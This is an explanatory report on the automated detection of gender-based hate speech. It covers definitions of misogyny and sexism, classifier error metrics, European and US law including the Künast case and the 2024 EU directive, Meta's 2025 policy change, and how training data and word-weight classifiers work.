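# Automated detection of gender-based hate speech and its conflict with free expression

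## What is gender-based hate speech, and what does it mean to detect it?

Gender-based hate speech attacks or degrades people, or incites hatred or violence against them, because of their gender or gender identity. It ranges from rape threats and slurs to jokes that demean women. Social media companies carry far more posts than their staff could read, so they use software to find such speech and act on it. The software sometimes removes posts that break no rules, such as a woman's account of the abuse she has received, and misses hostile posts that contain no abusive words.

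Removing a permitted post silences its author, and failing to remove abuse can silence its targets. Khan (2021), in *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression*, a report she wrote as the United Nations' Special Rapporteur on that right, argues that online violence and hate speech often drive women to censor themselves, post less or leave platforms.

### Hate speech, misogyny, sexism and offence

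There is no commonly agreed definition of online hate speech, according to *Online hate*, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' summary of its study of content moderation. A good starting point is the recommendation on hate speech from the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights. It covers expression that incites, promotes, spreads or justifies violence, hatred or discrimination against people, or that "denigrates them", because of characteristics that include sex and gender identity. Under this definition, a post can be hate speech even if it doesn't call for any action.

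The words "by reason of" matter most for detection, because a post can viciously attack a woman without attacking her for being a woman. Guest, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *An Expert Annotated Dataset for the Detection of Online Misogyny*, made this distinction in their instructions to six trained annotators, who labelled several thousand Reddit posts and comments. The annotators were to label a comment calling Hillary Clinton an idiot with no clue what she is talking about as a personal attack, not as misogyny. They were to label a comment that uses a gendered slur for her and wishes sexual violence on her to put her in her place as misogyny, because it attacks her for her sex.

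Misogyny is hostility toward women. Sexism is broader and includes belittling or stereotyping that may sound friendly. *Beyond Binary Moderation* (2025), a study of comments on the programming site GitHub, similarly treats sexism as prejudice or discrimination based on anyone's sex or gender, and misogyny as hatred or ingrained prejudice against women in particular. In 2019 the Council of Europe adopted the first internationally agreed definition of sexism, which covers any act, image, words or practice based on the idea that a person or group is inferior because of their sex. The philosopher Kate Manne's book *Down Girl* instead describes misogyny as a system that enforces social norms on women, so the effect of the hostility matters, not only the speaker's feelings.

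Gender-based hate speech also targets people who are not women. *Measuring Online Hate on 4chan using Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2025) classifies any attack on people for their gender, or for not fitting traditional gender roles, as gender-based hate.

Offensive speech insults or shocks but breaks no law. The Council of Europe's *Draft Recommendation on combating hate speech* (2022) sorts expression by severity into hate speech that calls for criminal law, hate speech that calls for civil or administrative law, and offensive or harmful speech that is too mild for any legal restriction and should be met with counter-speech or education. A platform may still ban speech that the law allows, because it writes its own rules.

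Any of these can be explicit or implicit. Explicit misogyny uses open slurs or threats. Implicit misogyny relies on insinuation, sarcasm, stereotypes or coded words, and *RAGing Against Misogyny* (Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues, 2026) notes that readers often need background knowledge to recognise it. For example, in forums for incels, men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, the ordinary first name "Stacy" is a contemptuous label for an attractive woman who is out of reach.

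### Hostile and benevolent sexism

The idea that sexism can sound friendly comes from social psychology. *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory* (Glick and Fiske, 1996) presented a questionnaire that measures two attitudes separately. Hostile sexism is antipathy toward women. One item, reproduced in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025), reads "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men." Benevolent sexism is the belief that women are pure and precious and that men should look after them, an attitude that feels positive to the person who holds it.

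In *Hostile and benevolent sexism*, Glick and Fiske compare the two attitudes on three subjects. On power, hostile sexists think men should dominate women, while benevolent sexists think men should protect them. On differences between the sexes, hostile sexists hold derogatory beliefs about women, while benevolent sexists idealise them. On sexuality, hostile sexists feel hostility, while benevolent sexists desire intimacy.

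Glick and Fiske found, across six studies with 2,250 respondents, that scores for hostile and benevolent sexism rise together. They later reported in *An ambivalent alliance*, which drew on more than 15,000 people in 19 nations, that the two forms coexist and complement each other in justifying inequality. Benevolent sexism rewards women who keep to conventional roles, while hostile sexism is directed at those who seem to be taking men's power. Orly Bareket and Susan Fiske, summarising their review of 654 studies for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, give the example of a boss who gives a woman simpler and safer tasks, holding back her career while believing he is being kind.

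Benevolent sexism is hard to detect because it tends to be phrased as praise, without the vocabulary that marks abuse. Examples are also hard to collect. Guest and colleagues describe a 2017 dataset by Jha and Mamidi with 2,254 hostile tweets and 712 benevolent ones. Jha and Mamidi found the benevolent tweets by searching for phrases such as "smart for a girl". Such a search misses phrases the researchers didn't think of, so the three-to-one ratio is weak evidence of how common each form is.

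### Whom it targets

Most gender-based hate speech targets women, but women do not necessarily receive more abuse overall. *How common are personal experiences of online hate among children in Australia?*, a survey of 2,302 children by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, found that 26% of girls and 25% of boys had experienced some kind of online hate. However, 14% of girls had experienced hate for being a girl, compared with 7% of boys for being a boy.

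Adults show a similar pattern. *Shooting the Messenger?* (2025), a study of social media replies to journalists, found no statistically significant difference in the total harassment and hate that men and women received. Once the researchers set aside general insults and political hate, sexist messages made up 13.15% of the replies to women and 5.88% of those to men, though these shares rest on only 28 and 41 messages. In the United States, ADL's *Online Hate and Harassment Survey 2022* found that 40% of harassed women attributed the harassment to their gender, compared with 14% of harassed men. The gap is narrower in eSafety's *Encounters with online hate*, which draws on a 2022 survey of Australian adults and found that 23% of women and 17% of men reported gendered hate. Those percentages must refer to adults who had experienced online hate, since only 18% of the whole sample had.

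FRA's researchers found that women were the main targets on all four platforms they studied in Bulgaria, Germany, Italy and Sweden. Their coders judged 53% of some 1,500 posts hateful. Because FRA gathered the posts by searching for specific keywords, that figure is far higher than the base rate, which is the share of all posts that violate a rule.

Some women face much more gender-based hate speech than others. Khan names journalists, politicians, human rights defenders and feminist activists, and adds that people who also belong to another marginalised group, such as migrants or people with disabilities, face more frequent and more concerted attacks.

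Trans and gender-diverse people are a small but heavily targeted group. In the Australian survey, 51% of trans and gender-diverse children had experienced hate for their gender identity. Only 49 children answered that question, so the figure is a rough indication at best. A companion page, eSafety's *How common are experiences of seeing online hate among children in Australia?*, reports that 38% of a much larger sample had seen hate against trans, non-binary or gender-diverse people, 35% against women or girls, and 24% against men or boys. Men also receive misogynistic abuse, for instance when someone attacks a man for being a feminist.

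### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier is a program that labels a post, here as "violates the rule" or "does not". Usually it first computes a score between 0 and 1. The platform sets a threshold, such as 0.8, and the system acts on every post that scores at or above it. Raising the threshold makes the system act on fewer posts.

Each decision has one of four outcomes.

| | The post breaks the rule | The post is permitted |
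|---|---|---|
| The system acts | True positive | False positive |
| The system does nothing | False negative | True negative |

Filling in the columns requires knowing which posts really break the rule. In practice, people decide this by reading and labeling the posts, and they often disagree. Guest's annotators reached a kappa of 0.484 on whether an entry was misogynistic, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

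Precision and recall summarise a detection system's errors. Precision is the share of flagged posts that violate the rule, and recall is the share of violating posts that the system flags. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 posts, of which 100 violate its rule, a base rate of 1%. The system flags 150 posts, and 75 of these are violations. Precision is 75 out of 150, or 50%, so half the flagged posts broke no rule. Recall is 75 out of 100, or 75%, so the system missed a quarter of the violating posts.

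Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, hides this. The system made 75 false positives and 25 false negatives in 10,000 decisions, so it is 99% accurate, but so is a program that never flags anything. Guest and colleagues saw the same effect with real data, where their first classifier had an accuracy of 0.93 and an F1 of only 0.43. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum), so it is low if either one is low. In the invented example it is 0.60. Researchers often report macro F1, which averages the F1 of each class so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. In the example, the permitted posts have an F1 above 0.99, so macro F1 is about 0.80, well above the 0.60 for the posts the system is meant to find.

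Recall alone can also mislead. Crescenzi and colleagues reasonably measured only recall, since every post in their test sets was misogynistic. A language model with no added background knowledge flagged 96.6% of their English set, but a program that flagged every post would score 100%. Their test didn't measure how many harmless posts the same model would flag.

### What happens to a flagged post

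A platform can remove a post that its software has flagged, but it has other options. It can show the post to fewer people, by keeping it out of recommendations or low in the feed, or add a label or warning screen. It can prompt the author to reconsider before the post goes up, or send them a warning afterwards. It can also send the post to a person for a decision. The Council of Europe's draft recommends removing illegal hate speech without delay, but for unclear and complex cases it suggests referral to a competent outside body and provisional steps, such as showing the post to fewer people or adding context.

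The harm a false positive does depends on the action the platform takes. A mistaken prompt delays the author by a few seconds, while a mistaken removal can keep her from reaching her audience that day. A platform can therefore set several thresholds on one score, with a high one for removal and a lower one for human review.

### Six example posts

Six invented posts illustrate the difficulties. Research papers in this field usually carry a content warning or redact their examples. With similar restraint, a slur appears here only where the point depends on that particular word, and a description replaces it everywhere else.

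1. An anonymous account sends a town councillor a message threatening to rape her. This is the easy one for software, because the words mean what they appear to mean. Guest's instructions list sexual violence under threatening language, and the Council of Europe's draft includes sexist threats among the expressions that states should make criminal. Whether the sender intends to act is a harder matter, and the text cannot settle it.

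2. A woman at a protest march writes that she and her friends are proud sluts. Guest's instructions give that word as an example of an explicitly insulting term for women. Here it is a reclaimed slur, one that members of the group it targets use among themselves as a mark of identity or solidarity. What makes the post hard is that the evidence for this reading (who is speaking, about whom, and where) lies mostly outside the sentence.

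3. A woman copies out an abusive message she has received and adds that she gets one like it every day. The difficulty is the gap between use and mention, that is, between abusing someone and quoting abuse in order to report or criticise it. Nearly every word of her post is abuse, and a few words of framing reverse its meaning.

4. "Women are too kind for politics." There is no slur, no threat and no named target, and the author may sincerely mean it as a compliment. It is benevolent sexism in a pure form: it idealises women and in the same breath shuts them out of power. The Council of Europe's *Combating Sexist Hate Speech*, a factsheet, lists "false compliments" among the forms that sexist hate speech takes. Others would call the post a poor opinion about politics, of the kind that people in a democracy are free to hold and to rebut.

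5. "This minister is an incompetent liar", said of a woman. People say this of male ministers every day, and criticism of those in power is close to the centre of what free expression protects. Guest's instructions would probably class it as a personal attack without misogyny. Strathern and Pfeffer (2022), in *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny*, working on tweets aimed at the actress Amber Heard after she accused Johnny Depp of domestic violence, put calling a woman a liar in one of their classes of explicit misogyny. Their scheme makes sense for a case in which disbelief was the main weapon against her, and it fits a quarrel over a minister's record much less well. A single post also reveals nothing about whether its author reserves the word for women.

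6. "Men are trash." Read literally, the post denigrates people by reason of their sex, and a definition that is neutral between the sexes covers it. Hostility toward men is a real attitude, and psychologists measure it with *The ambivalence toward men inventory*, a companion to Glick and Fiske's questionnaire. Against that, the Council of Europe's factsheet traces sexist hate speech to unequal power between women and men, which gives a reason to treat the post differently from the same sentence about women. Many who write it are also exaggerating, often in anger at what particular men have done, and a classifier that sees three words has no way to tell.

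## Where do law and platform rules draw the line between offensive and prohibited speech?

Most democracies allow offensive speech and punish threats, but they differ over hateful speech that contains no threat. US law protects nearly all of it, while many European states punish people who publicly stir up hatred. Platforms add stricter rules of their own, which they can change quickly.

### International law

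Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, protects freedom of expression. Any restriction a state places on speech must pass a three-part test. It must be set out in a rule clear enough for people to know in advance what they may say. It must serve an aim that the treaty recognises, such as protecting the rights of others. And it must be necessary and proportionate, which rules out a ban where a milder measure would work.

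Article 20(2) obliges states to prohibit "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" once it amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The list does not include gender, so as written, the article requires states to outlaw incitement to hatred of a religious group but lets them choose whether to outlaw incitement to hatred of women. Farrell and Kouadri Mostéfaoui, in *False Hopes in Automated Abuse Detection*, link the article to the concerns of its time, when colonial rule was breaking down, South Africa was under apartheid and antisemitism persisted in post-war Germany. In an influential but non-binding interpretation, David Kaye, Khan's predecessor as Special Rapporteur, argued in 2019 that states should read the list in light of later human rights law, which also covers sex and gender identity.

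How bad must speech be to count as incitement? The Rabat Plan of Action, which experts drew up in 2012 in a process run by the UN's human rights office, gives six factors:

- the social and political context
- the speaker's status
- the speaker's intent to incite an audience against a group
- the content and form of the speech
- how widely it spread
- how likely harm is, and how soon

A call to "deal with" feminists means something different when a militia leader says it on national radio than when an anonymous account posts it to ten followers. Of the factors in the Rabat test, only content and form are found entirely within the post, so a classifier that reads only the post lacks most of the evidence the test requires.

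### Speech that offends, shocks or disturbs

The best-known European statement that free expression protects offensive speech comes from a 1976 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. The court held that freedom of expression covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb", a passage that courts across Europe still cite. The case concerned Richard Handyside, a London publisher whom an English court had convicted of obscenity over *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a guide for schoolchildren with a chapter on sex. The European court nevertheless upheld his conviction.

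The same court has since held that speech can incite hatred without calling for violence or any other crime. In *Vejdeland v. Sweden* (2012), it upheld the convictions of activists whose leaflets, left in school lockers, described homosexuality as deviant and harmful to society. National courts must therefore judge much offensive speech case by case, and one such case took the German courts three years.

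### The Künast case

In 2019 a Facebook post attacked Renate Künast, a Green member of the German parliament and former agriculture minister, over a remark she had made in Berlin's state parliament in 1986. She had interjected a few words about violence during an exchange that touched on sex with children. The post added invented words that made her appear to approve of sex with children as long as nobody used force. Commenters responded with abuse, much of it sexual. One wrote a two-word obscenity combining the German for "filth" with a vulgar word for the female genitals.

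Künast did not know who the commenters were. According to LexBlog, a site for lawyers' commentary, she went to court for the right to obtain their user data from the platform. She could get the data only if the comments were unlawful, so the judges had to decide whether they were.

In September 2019 the Berlin Regional Court held that all 22 comments were permissible opinion. The judges reasoned that the commenters were reacting to a position they believed she had taken on a matter of public concern. They therefore considered the comments criticism, however crude, and held that as a politician she had to tolerate more of it. DW, the German broadcaster, quotes the court as placing the insults "a hair's breadth" from the limit of the acceptable. The two-word obscenity was among the comments the court found legal, according to *In drei Jahren durch alle Instanzen* (2022), a press release from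 HateAid, the organisation that supported her case.

The ruling caused an outcry, and the Berlin courts partly reversed it in stages. By March 2020 the appeal court, the Kammergericht, had found twelve of the comments unlawful. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court described them as excessively sexist, degrading and obscene, and noted that the commenters had hidden behind anonymity. It held that the other ten were disparaging but not criminal insults.

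The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) found that the Berlin judges had used the wrong test. Insult is a crime in Germany, and judges must normally weigh the speaker's freedom of expression against the target's honour when deciding whether a remark qualifies. Honour automatically takes precedence in only three narrow exceptions: abuse with no purpose except to denigrate (*Schmähung*), certain gross profanities, and attacks on human dignity. The appeal court decided that the ten comments were not *Schmähung* because they had some link to the dispute, and wrongly concluded from this that they were not insults, without weighing the two interests.

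The Constitutional Court also set out which factors to weigh. Free expression weighs more when a remark contributes to public debate, and less when it only stirs up feeling against a person. Criticism of the powerful gets particular protection, but this does not cover every kind of abuse. A written comment gets less leeway than words blurted out in a heated argument. The court added that protecting politicians also serves the public, because people will enter public life only if the law gives them enough protection. Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz's *Beleidigende Äußerungen über Politikerinnen und Politikern in sozialen Netzwerken* (2022), a briefing by a state parliament, calls this the court's first recognition that politicians have a special need for protection from contempt and agitation.

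The Constitutional Court sent the case back without itself declaring the ten comments criminal. In November 2022 the appeal court, applying a different test from the one used three years earlier, held that all 22 were unlawful insults.

Germany's Constitutional Court has also ruled for speakers, so the case does not show a general tightening of German law. In April 2024 the court sided with a speaker who had sharply criticised the government on social media, and the European Audiovisual Observatory considers that order an important precedent for reading remarks in context. Statement's news report *Two rulings in favour of free speech* describes two further decisions in which the court sided with people whom lower courts had convicted of insult. In all three cases the complaint was that judges had skipped the weighing or done it badly, and a classifier that scores only the words does no weighing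 at all.

### The EU's offence of incitement by gender

Künast relied on the law of insult, which protects one person's honour. Incitement laws protect groups, but many omit gender. The EU's 2008 rules on criminal hate speech cover race, colour, religion, descent and national or ethnic origin. Köver (2026) points out in *Wie weit ist Deutschland beim digitalen Gewaltschutz?* that Germany's incitement provision does not name gender either. However, an appeal court in Cologne held in 2020 that women can count as one of the sections of the population it protects.

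The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on combating violence against women and domestic violence* (Directive (EU) 2024/1385, 2024) requires member states to criminalise intentionally inciting violence or hatred against a group "defined by reference to gender", or against a member of such a group, by spreading material to the public online. The maximum sentence must be at least one year in prison.

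That definition requires intent, so a woman who reposts abuse to expose it commits no crime. It also requires incitement, so a sexist opinion alone is not enough. The material must be public, meaning open to a potentially unlimited number of people, so the offence does not cover posts in a group where a person decides whom to admit. States may narrow the offence further by punishing only conduct that is likely to disturb public order or that is threatening, abusive or insulting. Authorities must also take freedom of expression into account when deciding whether material amounts to incitement.

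The directive is broad enough for coded misogyny to be criminal. Its preamble accepts that inciting language does not always mention the target's gender, and that a court may infer the bias from the content as a whole or from the context. The directive's definitions omit "gender", which leaves national lawmakers to decide whether the offence protects trans people as such. Men are clearly covered, since "gender" is a characteristic rather than a particular group.

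A separate offence, cyber harassment, deals with attacks on individuals. It covers repeated threats that make someone seriously fear for her safety, and joining others in public threats or insults likely to cause her serious psychological harm. The second form targets online mobs, in which each message may be a mild insult but the number of messages causes the harm. Software that judges posts one at a time is poorly suited to detecting such attacks.

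The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, objected to the draft on free expression grounds. It warned that loose definitions could silence women, for instance if prosecutors treated an online campaign for reproductive rights as harassment, and urged states to keep careful judicial reasoning central to such decisions. The optional limits in the final text address part of this concern, but only in states that adopt them.

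Member states have until 14 June 2027 to write the directive into national law. Denmark is exempt. Progress is uneven:

- In Germany, the government's current bill on digital violence covers intimate images and secret tracking but does nothing about incitement by gender, according to Köver.
- Spain already punishes much of the conduct, and AIthropology Lab's *Penas con cifra, plazas sin cifra* (2026) locates the disputed gaps mainly in sexual deepfakes and unsolicited genital images.
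- Luxembourg's justice minister had a draft law on cyberviolence to present by June 2026, as Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Presents Draft Law to Combat Cyberviolence* (2026) reports.

In November 2026 the European Commission dropped a broader plan to add hate speech and hate crime to the list of serious offences on which the EU may legislate. The change needed the agreement of every government, and talks among them had stalled. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU planerar direktiv mot näthat*, quotes the Commission as now "considering" a directive on online incitement to violence and hatred. Alexandersson, who writes for a Swedish site that campaigns against internet regulation, suspects this is a way around the unanimity requirement, since a directive might pass by qualified majority if the Commission can find a legal basis for it. For now, the 2024 directive is the only EU law that makes incitement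 based on gender a crime.

### The United States

The First Amendment has no exception for hate speech. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on registering disparaging trademarks, in a case brought by an Asian American rock band that had named itself after a slur to reclaim it. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), officials may punish incitement only if the speaker meant to produce imminent lawless action and was likely to succeed. Most of the comments about Künast would be lawful in the United States.

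The First Amendment does not protect true threats, which are serious expressions of an intent to commit violence. The defendant in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), Billy Counterman, had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening new accounts each time she blocked him. Colorado's courts convicted him by asking whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Supreme Court set the conviction aside by seven votes to two, holding that the state must show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker knew others could take the words as a threat of violence and sent them anyway. Justice Elena Kagan explained for the majority that, without this requirement, people who fear a mistaken prosecution would hold back lawful speech as well.

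The dissenters, Justices Barrett and Thomas, thought the standard unfair to victims, who suffer the same fear whatever the sender had in mind. The majority's rule applies to punishment by the state, so a platform can remove a frightening message without proving anything about its author's state of mind.

The Constitution also protects platforms' freedom to set and enforce their own content rules. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis. The majority nevertheless explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges posts under its own content rules, much as a newspaper editor does, and that a state may not interfere merely to get a better balance of views. Justice Barrett's concurrence raised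 a question the Court left open: if a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leaves the judgement to the tool, has a human made the editorial choice that the First Amendment protects?

### What Meta changed in January 2025

A US platform may therefore choose whether to ban misogyny that the government must tolerate. On 7 January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, renamed its Hate Speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and loosened it. The policy still bans "direct attacks" on people because of their sex or gender identity, but less now counts as an attack.

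The Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) gives the clearest account of Meta's new wording. Meta set up the Board to review its moderation decisions, and the Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company. Four of the changes matter most here.

1. Users may allege mental illness or abnormality "when based on gender or sexual orientation". Meta justified this by pointing to political and religious debate about trans and gay people, but the wording refers to gender in general, so it seems to permit the same allegation about women.
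2. Users may call for excluding people by sex or gender from toilets, sports and certain schools. The earlier published exception covered only health and support groups.
3. The policy's introduction now promises room for sex-exclusive language about access to some military, police and teaching roles.
4. Meta deleted its ban on statements denying that a protected group exists. It also deleted a passage that had given calling women household objects or property as an example of banned speech, along with one about calling trans people "it".

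Meta presented the change as a correction. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the old rules had restricted topics of ordinary political argument, and that people should be able to say on Facebook what politicians can say in Congress. Meta argued more narrowly to the Board that removing indirect or ambiguous attacks would stop people from discussing ideas such as who may use which bathroom. It also argued that the new text was more transparent. Its internal guidance had already let users call for excluding trans people from sports, and let specialist teams approve similar calls about bathrooms, but the public had never seen those exceptions.

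Tech Policy Press' *Meta's Oversight Board Gives Hate a Pass* found that last fact disturbing rather than reassuring. GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, rejected the idea that the rules protect debate at all, calling the result "harassment that dehumanizes a vulnerable group". The Board itself mostly criticized Meta's procedure, saying the company had announced the changes hastily and published no assessment of their effect on human rights. It also objected to the word "transgenderism" in the policy, because it implies that being trans is an ideology, and asked Meta to remove it.

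The strongest argument for Meta's position is that moderators enforcing a rule against "denying existence" must draw a fine line through an ongoing political dispute. That argument is much weaker for the deleted example about women as property, because no parliament is debating that question. In the same announcement, Meta also cut back automated detection of less severe violations, and a later section covers the effects on error rates.

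### The gender identity debate videos

The Board's April 2025 decision concerned two 2024 posts by an account known for provocative anti-trans content. In a Facebook video, a woman confronts a trans woman in a university bathroom, and the caption calls the trans woman a "male student who thinks he's a girl". An Instagram video shows a trans girl winning a state-level race. Its caption names her, although she was a minor, and calls her a boy. The posts drew about 43,000 and 140,000 views, respectively. Meta left both up.

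A majority of the Board agreed with Meta and held that the posts broke neither the old hate speech rules nor the January rewrite. They reasoned that calling one trans woman male was rude but did not deny that trans people exist, and that neither post explicitly called for anyone's exclusion. Under the Rabat factors, they found violence or discrimination neither likely nor imminent. They added that removal would only drive such views to platforms where nobody contests them.

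The minority read the same captions as an attack on trans people as a group. They argued that writing that a trans woman merely "thinks" she is a girl, without qualification, treats all trans identity as delusion. Like the majority, they applied the Rabat factors, but they reached the opposite conclusion, citing the account's large following, its links to earlier harassment and threats, and rising violence against trans people. They argued that by the time harm is imminent, it is too late to prevent it.

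The members disagreed more over how much a post must contribute to harm before a platform should remove it than over the words themselves. The majority wanted a direct link between these posts and likely harm. The minority thought it was enough that the posts added to a climate in which violence becomes more likely. Some members of the majority took the middle position that human rights law allowed Meta to ban misgendering (describing trans people as the sex they do not identify with) but did not require it to.

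Meta's separate policy on bullying bans misgendering a private person, but it protected neither target. An adult target has to report the post herself, and the woman in the bathroom had not, although nine other users had. Meta told the Board that it would have found a violation if she had reported it. The athlete did not need to report the post because she was a minor, but Meta classed her as a "voluntary public figure" because she had given an interview to a school newspaper. The whole Board found that reason inadequate, but the majority still accepted the label because she had chosen to compete at state level. The minority replied that a child should not have to give up her sport to escape abuse.

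### The six example posts

The table applies these rules to the posts described earlier. The European column assumes that a state has adopted the directive.

| Post | EU member state | United States | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rape threat sent to a councillor | Crime | Crime if the sender was at least reckless | Banned |
| 2. "Proud sluts" | Lawful | Lawful | Permitted if she clearly means herself |
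| 3. Woman quoting abuse she received | Lawful | Lawful | Permitted if her purpose is clear |
| 4. "Women are too kind for politics" | Lawful | Lawful | Probably permitted |
| 5. "This minister is an incompetent liar" | Probably lawful | Lawful | Permitted |
| 6. "Men are trash" | Probably lawful | Lawful | Doubtful |

The threat, sent in one private message, is criminal in Europe under ordinary laws against threats. The directive adds little because its harassment offence covers threats only if they are repeated, and its incitement offence covers only public messages.

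Post 4 belittles women but does not call for hatred or exclusion. The Board's majority looked for an explicit call for exclusion and would not infer one. Post 5 is close to the kind of criticism of the powerful that the Constitutional Court gave extra weight. A German judge would still have to weigh the competing interests, and the outcome could change if the author added a sexual insult.

"Men are trash" is the hardest example to classify. The directive's offence covers men as well as women, but a court would need to find that the speaker intended to incite hatred. Farrell and Kouadri Mostéfaoui criticise this kind of symmetry because laws that protect a characteristic such as gender also protect groups that rarely face discrimination for it. Facebook's old rules also protected men and women equally, and for years its moderators removed the similar phrase "men are scum" as hate speech. The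 current policy makes allowances for people who curse a whole gender after a romantic break-up, so whether "men are trash" is allowed may depend on whether the speaker has just been through one.

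## How does a classifier decide that a post is misogynistic?

A classifier turns a post into numbers and combines them into a score. Most classifiers learn to do this from examples and contain no written statement of the rule they enforce. People label thousands of posts as misogynistic or not, and a training program adjusts the classifier until its scores match those labels as closely as possible. A newer method skips this labeling and training. It gives the written rule to a large language model (LLM), a model that generates text, and asks whether a post breaks the rule.

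The fourth example post, "Women are too kind for politics", is useful to follow through both methods because it contains no insult for the software to detect.

### Collecting the examples

Training a classifier requires many posts that break the rule, but such posts are rare. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that abuse may make up as little as 0.1% to 1% of online content. At 0.1%, people would have to read a million random posts to find about 1,000 abusive ones. Researchers therefore search for abusive posts, usually by keyword, and the choice of keywords affects what the classifier learns.

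In *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) built an early and widely used collection of sexist and racist tweets by searching for terms including "feminazi", "notallmen" and "MKR", the hashtag of the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, whose female contestants attracted sexist comments. They labelled 16,914 tweets, 3,383 of them as sexist. They then listed the strings of letters that pushed their classifier most strongly toward "sexist". Most of the top five were pieces of the word "sexist", but one was "kat", apparently because viewers had been attacking a contestant called Kat. A classifier with that weight would also give a slightly higher score to a post about skating, because "skating" contains "kat".

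Keyword searches also miss whatever the researchers did not think to search for. No plausible list of abusive terms would turn up the post about politics. Guest and colleagues avoided keywords by collecting whole conversations from 34 Reddit communities connected with misogyny and 71 chosen at random. Kirk and colleagues got a more varied sample by using six methods to pick 20,000 posts from Reddit and from Gab, a site popular with the far right. But 70% of the posts came from methods that used scores from Perspective, a toxicity classifier made by Google's Jigsaw unit, so abuse that Perspective scores inaccurately may be scarce in their data.

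### From words to a score

The simplest classifiers count words and ignore their order. Every word has a weight, which is positive if the word makes misogyny more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. The program adds up the weights of the words in the post, plus a constant, to get a total, *z*. The logistic function then turns *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

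Here e is about 2.718. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, large positive totals give scores near 1, and large negative totals give scores near 0.

The weights in this example are invented but realistic. The constant is −2.0, which is low because most posts are harmless. In the sexist post, "women" has a weight of 0.9, "kind" −0.4 and "politics" −0.3, and the other words have a weight of 0. The total is −1.8 and the score is 0.14, so a system with a threshold of 0.8 takes no action. In the marcher's harmless post saying that she and her friends are proud sluts, "sluts" has a weight of 4.0, "proud" −0.3 and "friends" −0.2. The total is 1.5 and the score is 0.82, so the system acts on the post.

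Training sets the weights. The program scores a labelled post, compares the score with the label (1 for misogynistic, 0 for not), and adjusts the weight of every word in the post to shrink the error. If people labelled the politics post misogynistic, the error is 1 − 0.14, or 0.86. With a step size of 0.1, the constant and the weights of all six words rise by 0.086. The post's score then rises from 0.14 to 0.23.

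That step also raises the weight of "women", so every post containing the word scores a little higher. Harmless posts about women lower the weight again if the training data includes enough of them. Guest and colleagues found that even a more advanced model relied too heavily on mentions of women. Of the 86 entries that their model wrongly flagged as misogynistic, 83 were not attacks of any kind, and all 83 referred to women.

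Word-count models usually improve on this basic design by giving more weight to words that appear in few posts. Many also count strings of letters to catch misspelled or disguised insults. Waseem and Hovy reached an F1 of 0.74 with strings of up to four letters, compared with 0.65 with whole words.

### Hateful or merely offensive?

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, tried to train a classifier to separate hate speech from speech that is only offensive. They started with a list of terms that internet users had identified as hateful and collected about 25,000 tweets that contained at least one of them. Three or more crowdworkers labelled each tweet as hate speech, as offensive but not hateful, or as neither. The researchers told them that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hate speech. The list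 mostly found tweets that were offensive but not hateful. The majority label was offensive for 76% of the tweets and hate speech for only 5%.

The resulting word-count model had an overall F1 of 0.90, but on hate speech alone its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61. Although it mislabelled only about 5% of the offensive tweets as hateful, there were about fifteen offensive tweets for every hateful one, so its false alarms outnumbered the hateful tweets it caught.

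The classifier also labelled most sexist tweets as offensive rather than hateful, because the crowdworkers had. They tended to treat racist and homophobic slurs as hateful and sexist insults as ordinary rudeness. Davidson and colleagues attributed this to social bias and warned that such biases pass into the software. Bias may not be the whole explanation, since many of the tweets quoted rap lyrics or used sexist words in everyday talk between friends. Either way, a platform that used this classifier to remove hate speech but allow offensive posts would leave most sexist abuse online.

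### The first misogyny competitions

Researchers often compare methods through a shared task. The organisers publish labelled posts, teams use them to build classifiers, and the organisers rank the classifiers on test posts whose labels they kept back. Two shared tasks on Automatic Misogyny Identification took place in 2018, one at the Spanish evaluation campaign IberEval and one at its Italian counterpart, EVALITA. *Online Hate Speech against Women* (Frenda, Ghanem and colleagues, 2019) describes the English training sets, which had 3,251 and 4,000 tweets. The organisers had found the tweets with keywords and hashtags about attacks on women. Slightly under half were misogynistic, and teams had to sort those into five types: stereotype and objectification, dominance, derailing, sexual harassment and threats of violence, and discredit.

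Frenda and colleagues' swear-word counts show how the search terms affected the data. In the IberEval set, misogynistic tweets averaged two swear words each and harmless ones averaged 1.2. Harmless tweets in Waseem and Hovy's collection averaged only about one swear word for every four tweets. A classifier trained on the IberEval set gets practice at telling abuse from other swearing, but very little with polite sexism.

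The next competition, HatEval, covered hate speech against women and immigrants in English and Spanish. Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019) report in *SemEval-2019 Task 5* that only about 10% of the tweets they labelled contained hate speech. They artificially raised the share to 42% in the test sets to give teams more balanced data.

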